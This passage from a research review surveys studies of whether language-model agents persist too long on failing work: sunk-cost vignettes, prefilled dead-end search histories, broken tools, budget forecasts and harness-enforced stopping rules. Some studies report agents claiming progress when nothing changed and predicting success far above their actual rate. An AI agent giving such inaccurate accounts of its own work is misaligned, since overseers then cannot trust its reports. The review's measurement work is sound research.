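The model chose the correct line despite the actors' wrong answers when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it usually answered wrongly when the prompt did. Sometimes it wrote that it was following the group while also stating the correct answer. Testing only the named version would have made the model look strongly conformist. A different model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed recall of the original material. When the prompt named the experiment and included an instruction to be agreeable, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines but in only 3.8% with an invented equivalent.

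Neither change affected the sunk cost results. The model behaved the same way with invented projects and no label, so its rational behaviour doesn't depend on recognising a famous question. But it may still have learned that past spending shouldn't count, and apply that lesson whenever a paragraph describes a failing project and asks for a decision. The names of the experiments could matter too, since the name of Asch's experiment indicates only what participants typically do, while "sunk cost fallacy" also indicates that they are wrong to do it.

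The bigger limitation is still that the prompts revealed the project's poor prospects, so a sentence about past spending would have needed a strong influence to change the model's decision. The result rules out a strong sunk-cost effect in this model, but not a weak one that would matter only in closer decisions.

A model's answer to a familiar question can be misleading. Jev, a newer kind of model from the company TypeSafe AI, makes fast decisions for other software to use. It picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, rather than writing text. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether it was more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable than the first, though people often think it is. Jev got the well-known version right in all 500 responses. In an edited version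 with the same logic, it got all 500 wrong, with average confidence above 94%. Across 30 further variations, it was wrong in 54% of responses. Its correct answers to the original question were therefore almost no evidence that it could apply the rule.

### The same answer at different odds

The same researchers gave Jev a sunk-cost question from Arkes and Blumer's 1985 paper and an edited version of it, each with and without an earlier investment. Jev refused to invest all 2,000 times, so the sunk-cost effect was zero on the usual measure.

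However, an earlier investment raised the average probability that Jev gave to investing by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points in every comparison. In the original question, the probability was 1.0% without an earlier investment. With one, it was 7.1% when "No" came first in the list of options and 5.9% when "Yes" came first. In the edited version, it rose from 0.0% to between 9.2% and 9.4%.

Jev's answer is whichever option has the higher probability, so with two options it changes only when a probability crosses 50%. The rise from 1% to 7.1% left the answer at "No", but it increased the odds of investing more than sevenfold, from about 1:99 to about 1:13. If an earlier investment multiplied the odds by the same amount in a closer case, where the probability of investing would otherwise be 30%, that probability would rise to about 76% and the answer would change. No experiment has tested whether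 the effect carries over in this way, but the calculation shows why a question with an obvious answer is a poor test for the bias.

Small shifts in a model's probabilities can also matter when its preferred answer stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model's probability for doing so is at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% sends the request to a person, even though automatic handling is still the model's first choice. A harness that ended an agent's run when its estimated chance of success fell below some limit would also be sensitive to small shifts.

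The other studies could easily have missed an effect of this size. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word, and at zero it never does. The study's eleven-point answer scale can catch some small shifts, but the paper recommends that future work look at the probabilities behind the answers. Bose used a temperature of 0.7, which still favours the likelier option. If a model's answer depended on a single word with a 7.1% probability, that word would appear in only about 2.5% of answers at this setting. With 160 answers per condition, Bose could rule out rates above 2.3% when no answer favoured continuing, so a shift like Jev's would have been at the limit of what the experiment could detect.

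Jev's probabilities don't show why the earlier investment mattered. Jev may give weight to the past spending itself, or it may treat the investment as a sign that the project once looked promising, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Arkes and Blumer's best-known comparison also changes both past spending and closeness to completion, so it can't separate their effects. The edited question helps show that the effect doesn't depend on one familiar text, but two questions are a small sample.

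### What a single question can test

A vignette isolates the influence of past investment better than a long task does. It states the project's prospects, so the model doesn't have to estimate them. The model's only action is to answer, so it can't reach the right conclusion and then fail to act on it. When Bose's model abandons a project at the same rate with and without the sentence about earlier investment, we can infer that the sentence didn't outweigh the stated prospects.

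The same features make it a poor guide to how agents behave. An agent repairing the online shop's payment code has only a series of test failures to judge by, some of which look like progress. It also reads a record of its own attempts, whereas in a vignette the money belongs to a fictional company and the model has done no work on the project. An agent could answer every question in this section correctly and still be badly prone to overestimating its chances, or to writing that an approach had failed and then trying it again.

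Better vignettes could close part of the gap. The decision rule from the start of the report shows how to write one. If a project has a 30% chance of bringing in $8 million, and stopping is worth nothing, a remaining cost of $2.4 million makes continuing and stopping equally good. An experimenter could keep those figures fixed, vary the past spending from nothing to $10 million, and record the model's probabilities along with its choices. Even a modest bias could then change the answer. Neither Bose's scenarios nor the questions to Jev put the model in such a balanced position. Testing many models on many scenarios would also help, as would leaving the prospects unstated in some scenarios so that the model has to infer them from evidence.

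Games with repeated choices are somewhat closer to an agent's situation. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models played a game in which people tend to stay with a goal after they should have switched. The player fills fishing nets by collecting three kinds of sea animal, and each round brings new offers of each kind, so a net that was worth filling at first may stop being the best choice. Two models, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stuck with their goals about as much as people did. Others ranged from one extreme to the other, and most differed from the human average. So some models do over-persist when they have to make a series of choices and track changing prospects themselves. Agents working on longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), eight of nine models became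 less likely to change their search strategy after a history of dead ends.

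## Does a record of failed work keep an agent on the same path?

A record of failed work often keeps an agent on the same path, though in most models the effect is small. The most direct evidence comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, in which Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services gave search agents a history of unsuccessful work and recorded how often the agents tried something else.

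### A trail that leads nowhere

The experiment used 200 invented worlds, each made of about two dozen short documents about fictional people, events and organisations, so that no model could answer from memory. The agent had one tool that searched the documents by keyword and returned up to three results, and another that opened a document. It could make up to 12 calls before it had to answer.

In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator. In 1951 Hollman left the observatory and started an organisation in Harrowgate. That organisation was Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents lead from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, but never connect to the curator.

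In the dead-end condition, the agent's context already contains ten searches along this useless trail, in the same form as its own tool calls. The first search is for the organising committee and the second is for Kalvane's biography. The tenth is followed by an instruction to continue the investigation "from where you left off" and answer the question. The agent still has all 12 of its calls, and the results of the first search include a clue to the right trail, the document on the Halcyon delegation.

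A long history might make an agent search less well regardless of its content. To control for this, Xiao and Yu gave other runs a neutral history of almost the same length, with the same number of searches and results, but about unrelated documents from the same world. A third set of runs started with no history.

An agent counts as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returns mostly results from the useful trail. This test is lenient, and an agent that fails it has never properly searched the right area. But it may not have kept searching the wrong area, because an agent that immediately gives a wrong answer also counts as not switching.

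### How much of the effect comes from the dead end

With no history, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next found the useful trail in 100% of worlds. With the neutral history it did so in 87%, and with the dead-end history in 23.5%. The total fall is 76.5 percentage points, which splits into two parts:

100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5

A history of that length accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. Two dead-end steps alone caused a large drop.

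No other model came close to this. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each agent switched.

| Model | After neutral history | After dead-end history | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
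| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For every model except Qwen3-Next, length alone made no difference. The drop for GPT-5.6 Luna was only seven worlds out of 197, but it was statistically significant. More capable models don't seem to be safer, since Opus 5 had a larger drop than the cheaper Claude models. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety layer blocks fabricated tool histories.

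*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found essentially no such effect, but its vignettes stated the project's prospects, while these agents have to judge the record of failed work themselves.

That difference also makes the search result harder to interpret. The neutral history removes the evidence about the trail as well as the signs of work. The dead-end documents are about the Norwick Trials and may make the trail look promising, so an agent that stays on it may be misjudging the trail's prospects. The agent may also be following the instruction to continue from where it left off, which would direct it towards Kalvane only if the history was about her.

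### When agents do the searching themselves

The agent did not run the ten prefilled searches itself, and it might respond differently to a record of its own work. In an exploratory version without prefilled searches, Xiao and Yu had the search tool favour dead-end documents for the agent's first five searches and then work normally.

Many runs ended before the sixth search, which makes the results hard to interpret. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by the forged history, reached the sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs when it did the work itself. It switched in 24 of those 25, but they may be unusual, since an agent that keeps searching may also be more likely to search elsewhere.

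This problem doesn't affect Opus 5, which reached the sixth search in 199 of 200 runs. It switched in 85% of those runs, about the same rate as after the prefilled dead end. Haiku 4.5 reached the sixth search in 76 runs and switched in only 49% of them, compared with 93% after the prefilled history. The experiment had no matching group whose first five searches led somewhere neutral, so these figures can't show how much of the failure to switch came from the dead end.

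The worlds are also very simple. A typical document is 17 or 18 words long, and the agent searches by keyword. Real documents would make a dead end harder to recognise, but they might also contain more hints that the answer is elsewhere.

### Whose work it was

Xiao and Yu also tested the effect of ownership. They turned the dead-end searches into a list of notes and placed it before the question. They introduced the notes either as "the work you have done so far on this question" or as notes written by a previous assistant.

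None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it switched when the work was its own and when it was someone else's. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next had the largest gap, at eight points, but it switched less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of what was expected.

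This counts against self-justification, which would make an agent give up another assistant's dead end more readily than its own.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, with the same narrow margins of error as in comparisons where the agents switched every time. These agents therefore probably switched in nearly every world under both descriptions. If so, the notes barely reduced switching, which left little or no effect for ownership to change. A stronger test would vary ownership while presenting the dead end as tool calls, because the dead end did reduce switching in that format.

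Ten dead-end searches shown as tool calls reduced Opus 5's switching by 15 points, while a summary of the same searches seems to have had very little effect. This difference fits a simpler explanation, that the model is continuing the pattern in its context. Language models write by predicting what comes next, and after ten searches about an organising committee, another one is a likely continuation. This explanation doesn't involve attachment to past work, and it gives no reason to expect ownership to matter.

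### The pull of the text itself

Gumaan (2026) tested something close to this explanation in *Feedback That Backfires*. The study put six small models at a point where a particular tool call would fail and measured how likely each was to write that call, before any attempt and again with the failed call and its error message in the context. The average probability of choosing that call from four possible actions rose from 6% to 54% after the failure was added.

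Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and the text of the call accounted for 83% of it, so misunderstanding the error was not the models' main problem. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. But the largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 80 billion for Qwen3-Next, and larger models may make better use of error messages.

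Larger models do show a similar pull, at least when they solve problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong draft solutions to mathematics, science and coding questions, and asked them to check the drafts before answering. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 89% to 88%.

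The models were partly reusing the structure of the drafts. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, solutions written after a wrong draft were more similar to it than solutions written from scratch. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. The drafts came from the three best open models on each task, so most of the models were following another model's mistakes. This again suggests that a model doesn't need to have written the failed work to be influenced by it.

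### Does the record make failure more likely?

An agent could stay on the same path a little longer and still finish its task. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured how failed steps affected Qwen3-8B's final success in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its record contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of the text. This comparison can't show that the record does harm, because difficult tasks lead to both more failed actions and more failed runs. To test the record's effect, Wang and colleagues paused runs partway through and added failed actions, with their error messages, to the record. They did not change the simulated house or the number of moves the agent had left. In other copies of the run, they inserted neutral text of the same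 length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when they inserted the text a quarter of the way through.

| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Extra harm from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |

Halfway through the run, the extra harm was between 2.0 and 3.0 points. The researchers repeated the earlier tests three times and got nearly the same numbers. The extra harm is real but small, and it doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures. With three turns inserted, about two-thirds of the damage came from the added length, which had no effect on most of Xiao and Yu's agents. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than most of their models, and irrelevant text may affect it more.

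Deleting one failed turn from the record raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These gains come from different sets of runs, because only runs with at least two failures could have two deleted, so the larger gain doesn't mean that a second failure is especially harmful. Deletion also shortens the context, which may account for some of the gain.

Gumaan found that, in the small models, deleting a failed call from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it there. Deletion returns the context to what it was before the attempt, so the model tends to make the same call again. Deletion may work better when other steps follow the failure, because the context then differs from the one that produced the mistake.

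*The Cost of Failure* doesn't measure switching, so the lower success rates could come from distraction or persistence. One of its examples looks like persistence. The agent picks up a bowl, tries an action that isn't available, and then makes one invalid attempt after another.

### Loops on the web

Agents that use websites often repeat the same action. In *StressWeb* (2026), a test of how web agents cope with disruption, 58.4% of runs under normal conditions contained identical actions in a row. In two altered versions of the environment, the figure was over 96%, and the longest streak was 92 identical actions. These figures probably overstate how often agents are stuck, because some repeats may be harmless, such as scrolling down a long page.

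In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used a stricter measure on 104 tasks on live websites, counting the failures in which an agent took the same action more than three times. The share was 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10.4% for GPT-5 nano and 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Actions that changed nothing on the page were much more common, making up about 34% of GPT-5 nano's actions and 41% of Gemini's, even though Gemini repeated itself least.

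In one of their examples, GPT-5 nano is looking for deals at a theme park called Great Escape. It tries three times to select the park from a menu and fails each time, clicking on the menu between attempts. A check for identical actions in a row would miss this loop, because the agent alternates between two actions.

Weaker agents can often get stuck in loops. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs by an agent with 4 billion parameters and found unproductive repetition in 71% of them. In 29% of the runs, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. Planning ahead doesn't seem to help much. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), 21% of the actions of an agent that decided step by step were repeats, compared with 19% for an agent that wrote a full plan first. The harness stopped both agents after more than three repeats on the same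 page, so they might have repeated themselves more without that limit.

These studies show that loops are common, but not that the record of earlier attempts causes them, because none compares agents on the same page with and without that record. *BrowserForge* attributes the click loops to failures of perception, in which the agent misses its target and doesn't notice that nothing happened. If the page looks the same as before, the action that seemed best before will probably seem best again, even to an agent with no history. Repeating it would then be a misjudgement rather than escalation in the strict sense.

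### Giving up a half-full net

In the fishing-net game from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, the player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible and scores a point for each full one. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching kinds means losing everything in it.

Suppose a player has 20 crabs in a net and needs 33, and each round offers either 2 crabs or 11 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, finishing with crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with octopuses takes three, so the player should switch and lose the 20 crabs. If the net already held 31 crabs, the player should stay, because finishing would take only one more round. The crabs already caught matter only because they reduce the number of rounds left.

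Gaia Molinaro and her colleagues ran each of five models 40 times and calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player scores zero, and a positive score means staying too long. The average score was 3.17 for people, 2.67 for Qwen3 32B, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.55 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no measurable score because it switched goals once in 10 of its runs and never in the other 30.

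Staying somewhat too long did not greatly reduce the number of nets filled. People filled 38.6 on average, Gemini 39.0 and GPT-5 36.7. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, tended to leave too early, with a bias score of −1.68, and filled only 20.1 nets. Its choices were also erratic in other ways, so leaving early may not explain the whole gap.

The human research behind the game offers two explanations for staying with a goal too long, neither of which depends on self-justification. According to *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, people pay more attention to information about their current goal and so become less sensitive to attractive alternatives. *Building momentum* proposes that people estimate a goal's future value from its momentum. This does little harm when the value changes gradually, but the fishing game also has sudden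 jumps, and a player relying on momentum would presumably be slow to react to them.

Molinaro and colleagues saw more extreme persistence in another game, where players choose which potion to brew and try to discover its recipe. GPT-5.4 played it through a web browser, as the human participants had. It tended to keep choosing the same potion and ingredients, whether or not they worked. In the median run, it never found a correct recipe during the 144 rounds in which it could choose freely.

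## Do agents know when they are failing, and do they act on it?

Agents usually recognise a useless search result, but most keep searching anyway. They are much worse at predicting whether a whole run will succeed, and tend to be too optimistic.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions that required two facts and gave them a tool for searching ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent had eight actions, including submitting its answer. When the researchers made the tool fail, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question, so they knew at every step whether the result could help.

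In one of the six versions the tool worked throughout, and in another it failed throughout. In three more it recovered after one, two or three bad results, and in the last it failed from the third result onwards. An agent that gives up at the first bad result will lose answers in some versions, and one that never gives up will run out of actions in others.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question never entered the agent's own context. In another copy, they asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. The researchers could then compare the agent's judgement of the result, its estimated chances of success, and what it did next.

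Wherever the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Four of the five models checked called a paragraph containing a needed fact useful 77 to 98% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't simply calling everything useless.

Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions, which counted as a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions on its own. When the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right from memory.

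Over-optimism explains only some of this. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually continued even when their own estimates favoured answering immediately. Llama-3.1-8B stopped to answer at only 32 of 595 such decision points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

However, the basic prompt gave the agents little reason to stop, because it left out the limit of eight actions and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong. An agent that thinks it can search without limit or penalty loses nothing by trying again. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested prompts that included this information.

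### What an agent stops on

Success rates can't show what makes an agent stop. One agent might always answer at its sixth action, another at its last permitted action, and a third after five useless results. All three could have the same success rate, but the second would waste many more searches if its budget doubled.

Comparing stopping rates after many failures and after few doesn't show whether an agent responds to failure, because failures accumulate over time. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action looked highly sensitive to failure on this measure, even though it ignored the results.

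The researchers' solution, the time-matched contrast, compares different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has just seen its fifth result. In some runs it has judged all five useless, and in others it judged the second useful and the last three useless. The contrast is the rate of answering in the first group minus the rate in the second, so rates of 40% and 10% give a contrast of +0.30. An agent scores zero if its decision to answer depends only on the step number, and above zero if it answers more often after an unbroken series of useless results.

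Without help, all four open models were slightly less likely to stop after an unbroken series of failures, with contrasts from −0.02 to −0.11. An agent that has found something useful also has more reason to answer, so these contrasts alone don't show escalation. When Zhang and colleagues statistically separated the effect of failures from the effect of finding something useful, each further useless result lowered the small models' chance of stopping to answer by only one or two percentage points.

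### Telling the agent more

Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows the average percentage success across the six versions, and the time-matched contrast for two of the models.

| Remedy | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-8B contrast | Qwen3-32B success | Qwen3-32B contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | −0.06 | 50.9 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3 | −0.32 | 51.7 | +0.01 |
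| Stated budget | 46.4 | −0.20 | 58.1 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | 43.9 | −0.18 | 52.6 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | 45.8 | −0.19 | 57.5 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | 42.6 | −0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | 47.4 | +0.33 | 57.2 | +0.33 |

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to two of the small models, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

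Stating the action budget and showing a counter of remaining actions raised the success rate of all four open models. But when a tool was broken, the small models gave most of their answers at the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer, making about twice as many searches without getting more answers right.

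Waiting until the deadline isn't a mistake if searches carry no penalty, because C in the decision rule is then zero. The experiment tested this by awarding one point for a correct answer and deducting 0.05 for each search, so two more searches after five useless results would lose 0.1 points. The small models still waited for the deadline. Only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on the search results.

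Under the stated rule, agents were supposed to stop searching after five consecutive useless results and answer from their own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it some of the time, while the other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. The small models still didn't stop on the count when the harness wrote the running count into the context and asked them to weigh their options, so losing count wasn't the main problem. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19.2% to 36.0% with this change, but only because it answered early in general.

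Stating a price worked very well for Haiku 4.5, judged only by correct answers. On 200 questions, its success rate was 51.8% without help, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the price. With the price, it answered almost every question, but its stopping didn't follow the evidence. Some of the lead over the enforced rule may also come from a software change, because the later runs corrected badly formatted replies, while the earlier ones lost a few per cent of questions to formatting errors and cut-off text.

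### Letting the harness decide

Under the enforced rule, when the agent judges five results in a row useless, the harness withdraws the search tools for that turn and prompts it for a final answer. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Haiku 4.5. For the models tested with a doubled budget, the typical stopping point didn't change.

The rule makes the contrast positive by design, so the gain in success is more informative. Only part of that gain comes from good timing. Zhang and colleagues also ran the rule with the agent's "useless" judgements replaced by equally frequent ones at random steps. In the three small models, the real judgements raised success by only 1.1 to 2.9 points more than the random ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random judgements produced about three-quarters of the gain, so making the agent answer helped a lot even when the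 timing was random.

The harness may not need the agent's judgement, because counting the words a result shared with the question worked about as well. That check would probably do worse if a broken tool returned plausible material. When the failed results were on topic but unhelpful, the open models still called them useless 84 to 97% of the time. After five such judgements, they gave an answer on only 2 to 23% of questions.

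A fixed limit can also stop an agent too soon. The researchers set the limit at five because their tools recovered after at most three failures. In an extra test where the tool recovered after five, enforcing the limit cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%.

The agents might have persisted because they were reluctant to guess, since leaving the tool usually meant answering from memory. To test this, Zhang and colleagues offered a slower backup tool that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. Llama succeeded on 5% of questions, compared with 50% when its main tool worked. Reluctance to guess may therefore explain some of Qwen3-32B's persistence, but it can't explain why Llama stayed with a broken tool when a working one was available.

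### Claude Sonnet 5 and reasoning models

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without help. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the tool failed throughout. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgements, so they compared, at the same step, runs in which the tool had failed from the start with runs in which it had failed from the third result. Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure, while Haiku 4.5 was 2 points less likely.

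Sonnet 5 still often went on too long. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of the 100 questions with a broken tool. Without the rule, Sonnet 5 ran out of actions on 29 of those 65 questions (45%), while Haiku 4.5 did so on 282 of 284 comparable questions. The rule raised Sonnet 5's success with the broken tool from 40% to 51%, but its average gain of 2.2 points over all six versions could be due to chance. Results from one model on 100 questions can't establish that the problem is disappearing as models improve.

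More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that no longer continues too long may give up too soon. When the tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before seeing a real result on 47% of questions.

### Forecasting the whole run

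Recognising a bad search result is much easier than predicting how a run will end. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested such predictions by replaying finished runs. The researchers first recorded an agent working on a task without a spending limit. They then showed the same model the record up to each turn, along with the spending so far and a budget. The model had to give a range for how much more it needed to spend, or declare that it could not succeed within the budget. The researchers scored each forecast against what had happened in the original run.

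Developers measure a model's use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Suppose a model has a budget of 2,500 tokens. After using 1,000, it forecasts that it needs another 500 to 800, but the recorded run used another 1,400. The forecast was too optimistic, even though the run's total of 2,400 was within budget.

Five models made forecasts on four tasks: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions by searching, repairing software, and managing a simulated warehouse. On every task, every model underestimated the resources it still needed more often than it overestimated them, and the weaker models were more optimistic.

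The agents also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that success was possible in more than 70% of forecasts made after 60% of the budget had been used. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Models that are better at a task aren't reliably better at forecasting it. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, which would mean that success rates account for only about 12% of the variation in forecasting quality. The paper is inconsistent about whether this figure concerns the accuracy of the cost ranges or forecasts of success. Only 15 of the 20 model-task pairs have a success rate, since the warehouse task has none. Among those 15, the positive link in the published figures disappears without Qwen3 235B, which had the lowest success rate on all three tasks and was usually the worst forecaster.

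*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should hold back. Models that were better at completing tasks were not meaningfully better at knowing when to hold back. Declining an unsuitable task differs from abandoning a failing one, but both require an agent to consider not proceeding.

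### Acting on the forecast

The forecasts can be useful even though they are optimistic. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model declared success impossible. The tokens spent on failed runs would have fallen by an amount ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 64% for GPT-5.2. Success rates would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

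One reason the savings are so large, even though the models recognise failure late, is that a single early alarm is enough to end a run, even if most forecasts at that stage are still optimistic. Another is that the totals combine very different tasks, with savings of 42 to 91% in the warehouse, 7 to 51% in software repair, and 0 to 19% in question answering. The researchers chose the warehouse targets and budgets so that half the cases were unreachable, sometimes by a wide margin, and such cases may be easier to spot than ordinary failures. The software repair figures are therefore a better guide to what a coding agent might save.

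Training can improve the forecasts. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy at saying whether success was possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%. The untrained model did worse than that, which suggests part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required form. Cost remained hard to predict, and even after further training the true figure fell within the model's predicted range only 47% of the time.

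Doubts in the middle of a run were less useful in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which followed coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its success rate was 27%. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so stopping when they became low would also have ended many runs that would have succeeded.

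The models became confident again after the work was finished. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average but succeeded 22% of the time. Telling the reviewing agent to look for faults, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced this overconfidence.

In web research, an agent's confidence becomes a useful indicator of success only at the very end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step. If one successful and one failed run are picked at random, the successful one has the higher final confidence score about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and halfway through the run the figure was no more than 60%. If a harness stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the stopped runs would have failed anyway, compared with 62% of all runs.

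Li and colleagues attribute this to how often the agents changed direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. An agent's low confidence in a search it is about to drop is weak evidence about how the next one will go. The frequent changes also show that agents often abandon unpromising searches in ordinary work, although a record of dead ends can make some of them slower to switch.

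Confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where the comparable halfway figures were 66 to 78%. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change files, which makes it harder to start afresh. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study also changed files and scored only 51 to 64% at the halfway point. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one asked the working agent while the other asked a separate reviewer.

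### One bad result and the whole run

The broken-tool experiment found correct judgements that agents didn't act on, while *BAGEN* found mistaken forecasts. These findings are compatible because the models had different tasks. An agent can judge its last result just by comparing it with the question it was given. It can't forecast the run without guessing whether the tool will recover, whether it will think of a better approach, and how much that will cost. An agent repairing the online shop's payment code could correctly recognise every failed test and still wrongly believe that its next change had a 70% chance of working.

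*BAGEN* can't show whether agents act on their forecasts, because the models made the forecasts only when the researchers replayed the finished runs. An agent that continued in a run the model later declared impossible did not contradict itself, because the forecast was about success within a budget and the original run had no such limit. The evidence that agents act against their own judgement comes mainly from the broken-tool case, particularly from the models that continued when their own estimates favoured answering.

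Neither study shows escalation in the strict sense. The histories that Zhang and colleagues compared contained different evidence, and Lin and colleagues didn't vary past effort separately from the information it had produced. Over-optimism and inaction are enough to explain most of what they found, without any tendency to persist because of work already done.

Measuring how much an agent loses by not acting also requires a fair standard of comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes one for long business simulations in which conditions such as customer demand change without the agent being told. It compares the agent with a player that sees only what the agent sees and draws the best inferences from it. A player that could see the change directly would be an unfair standard, because part of its advantage would come from knowing more. *STOCKTAKE* also records how long the agent takes to notice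 the change and whether it then acts.

Agents can also misjudge single steps. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on household tasks in a simulated home. The researchers sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress. At each step, the model reported what its last action had achieved and forecast how the task would end. The forecasts began close to complete success and fell as the work went on, but stayed too high. Models also often reported progress when nothing had changed.

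These mistakes carried over into the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same step, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 31 percentage points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points. In one run, the simulation made the agent drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model noticed its empty hand and reported that it had probably finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor. A harness counting consecutive useless steps would then have reset its count. Where agents make this kind of mistake, an enforced rule needs a better source of judgements than the agent itself, such as a direct check on the result or a separately trained monitor.

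## What happens when a persistent agent cannot finish its task within the rules?

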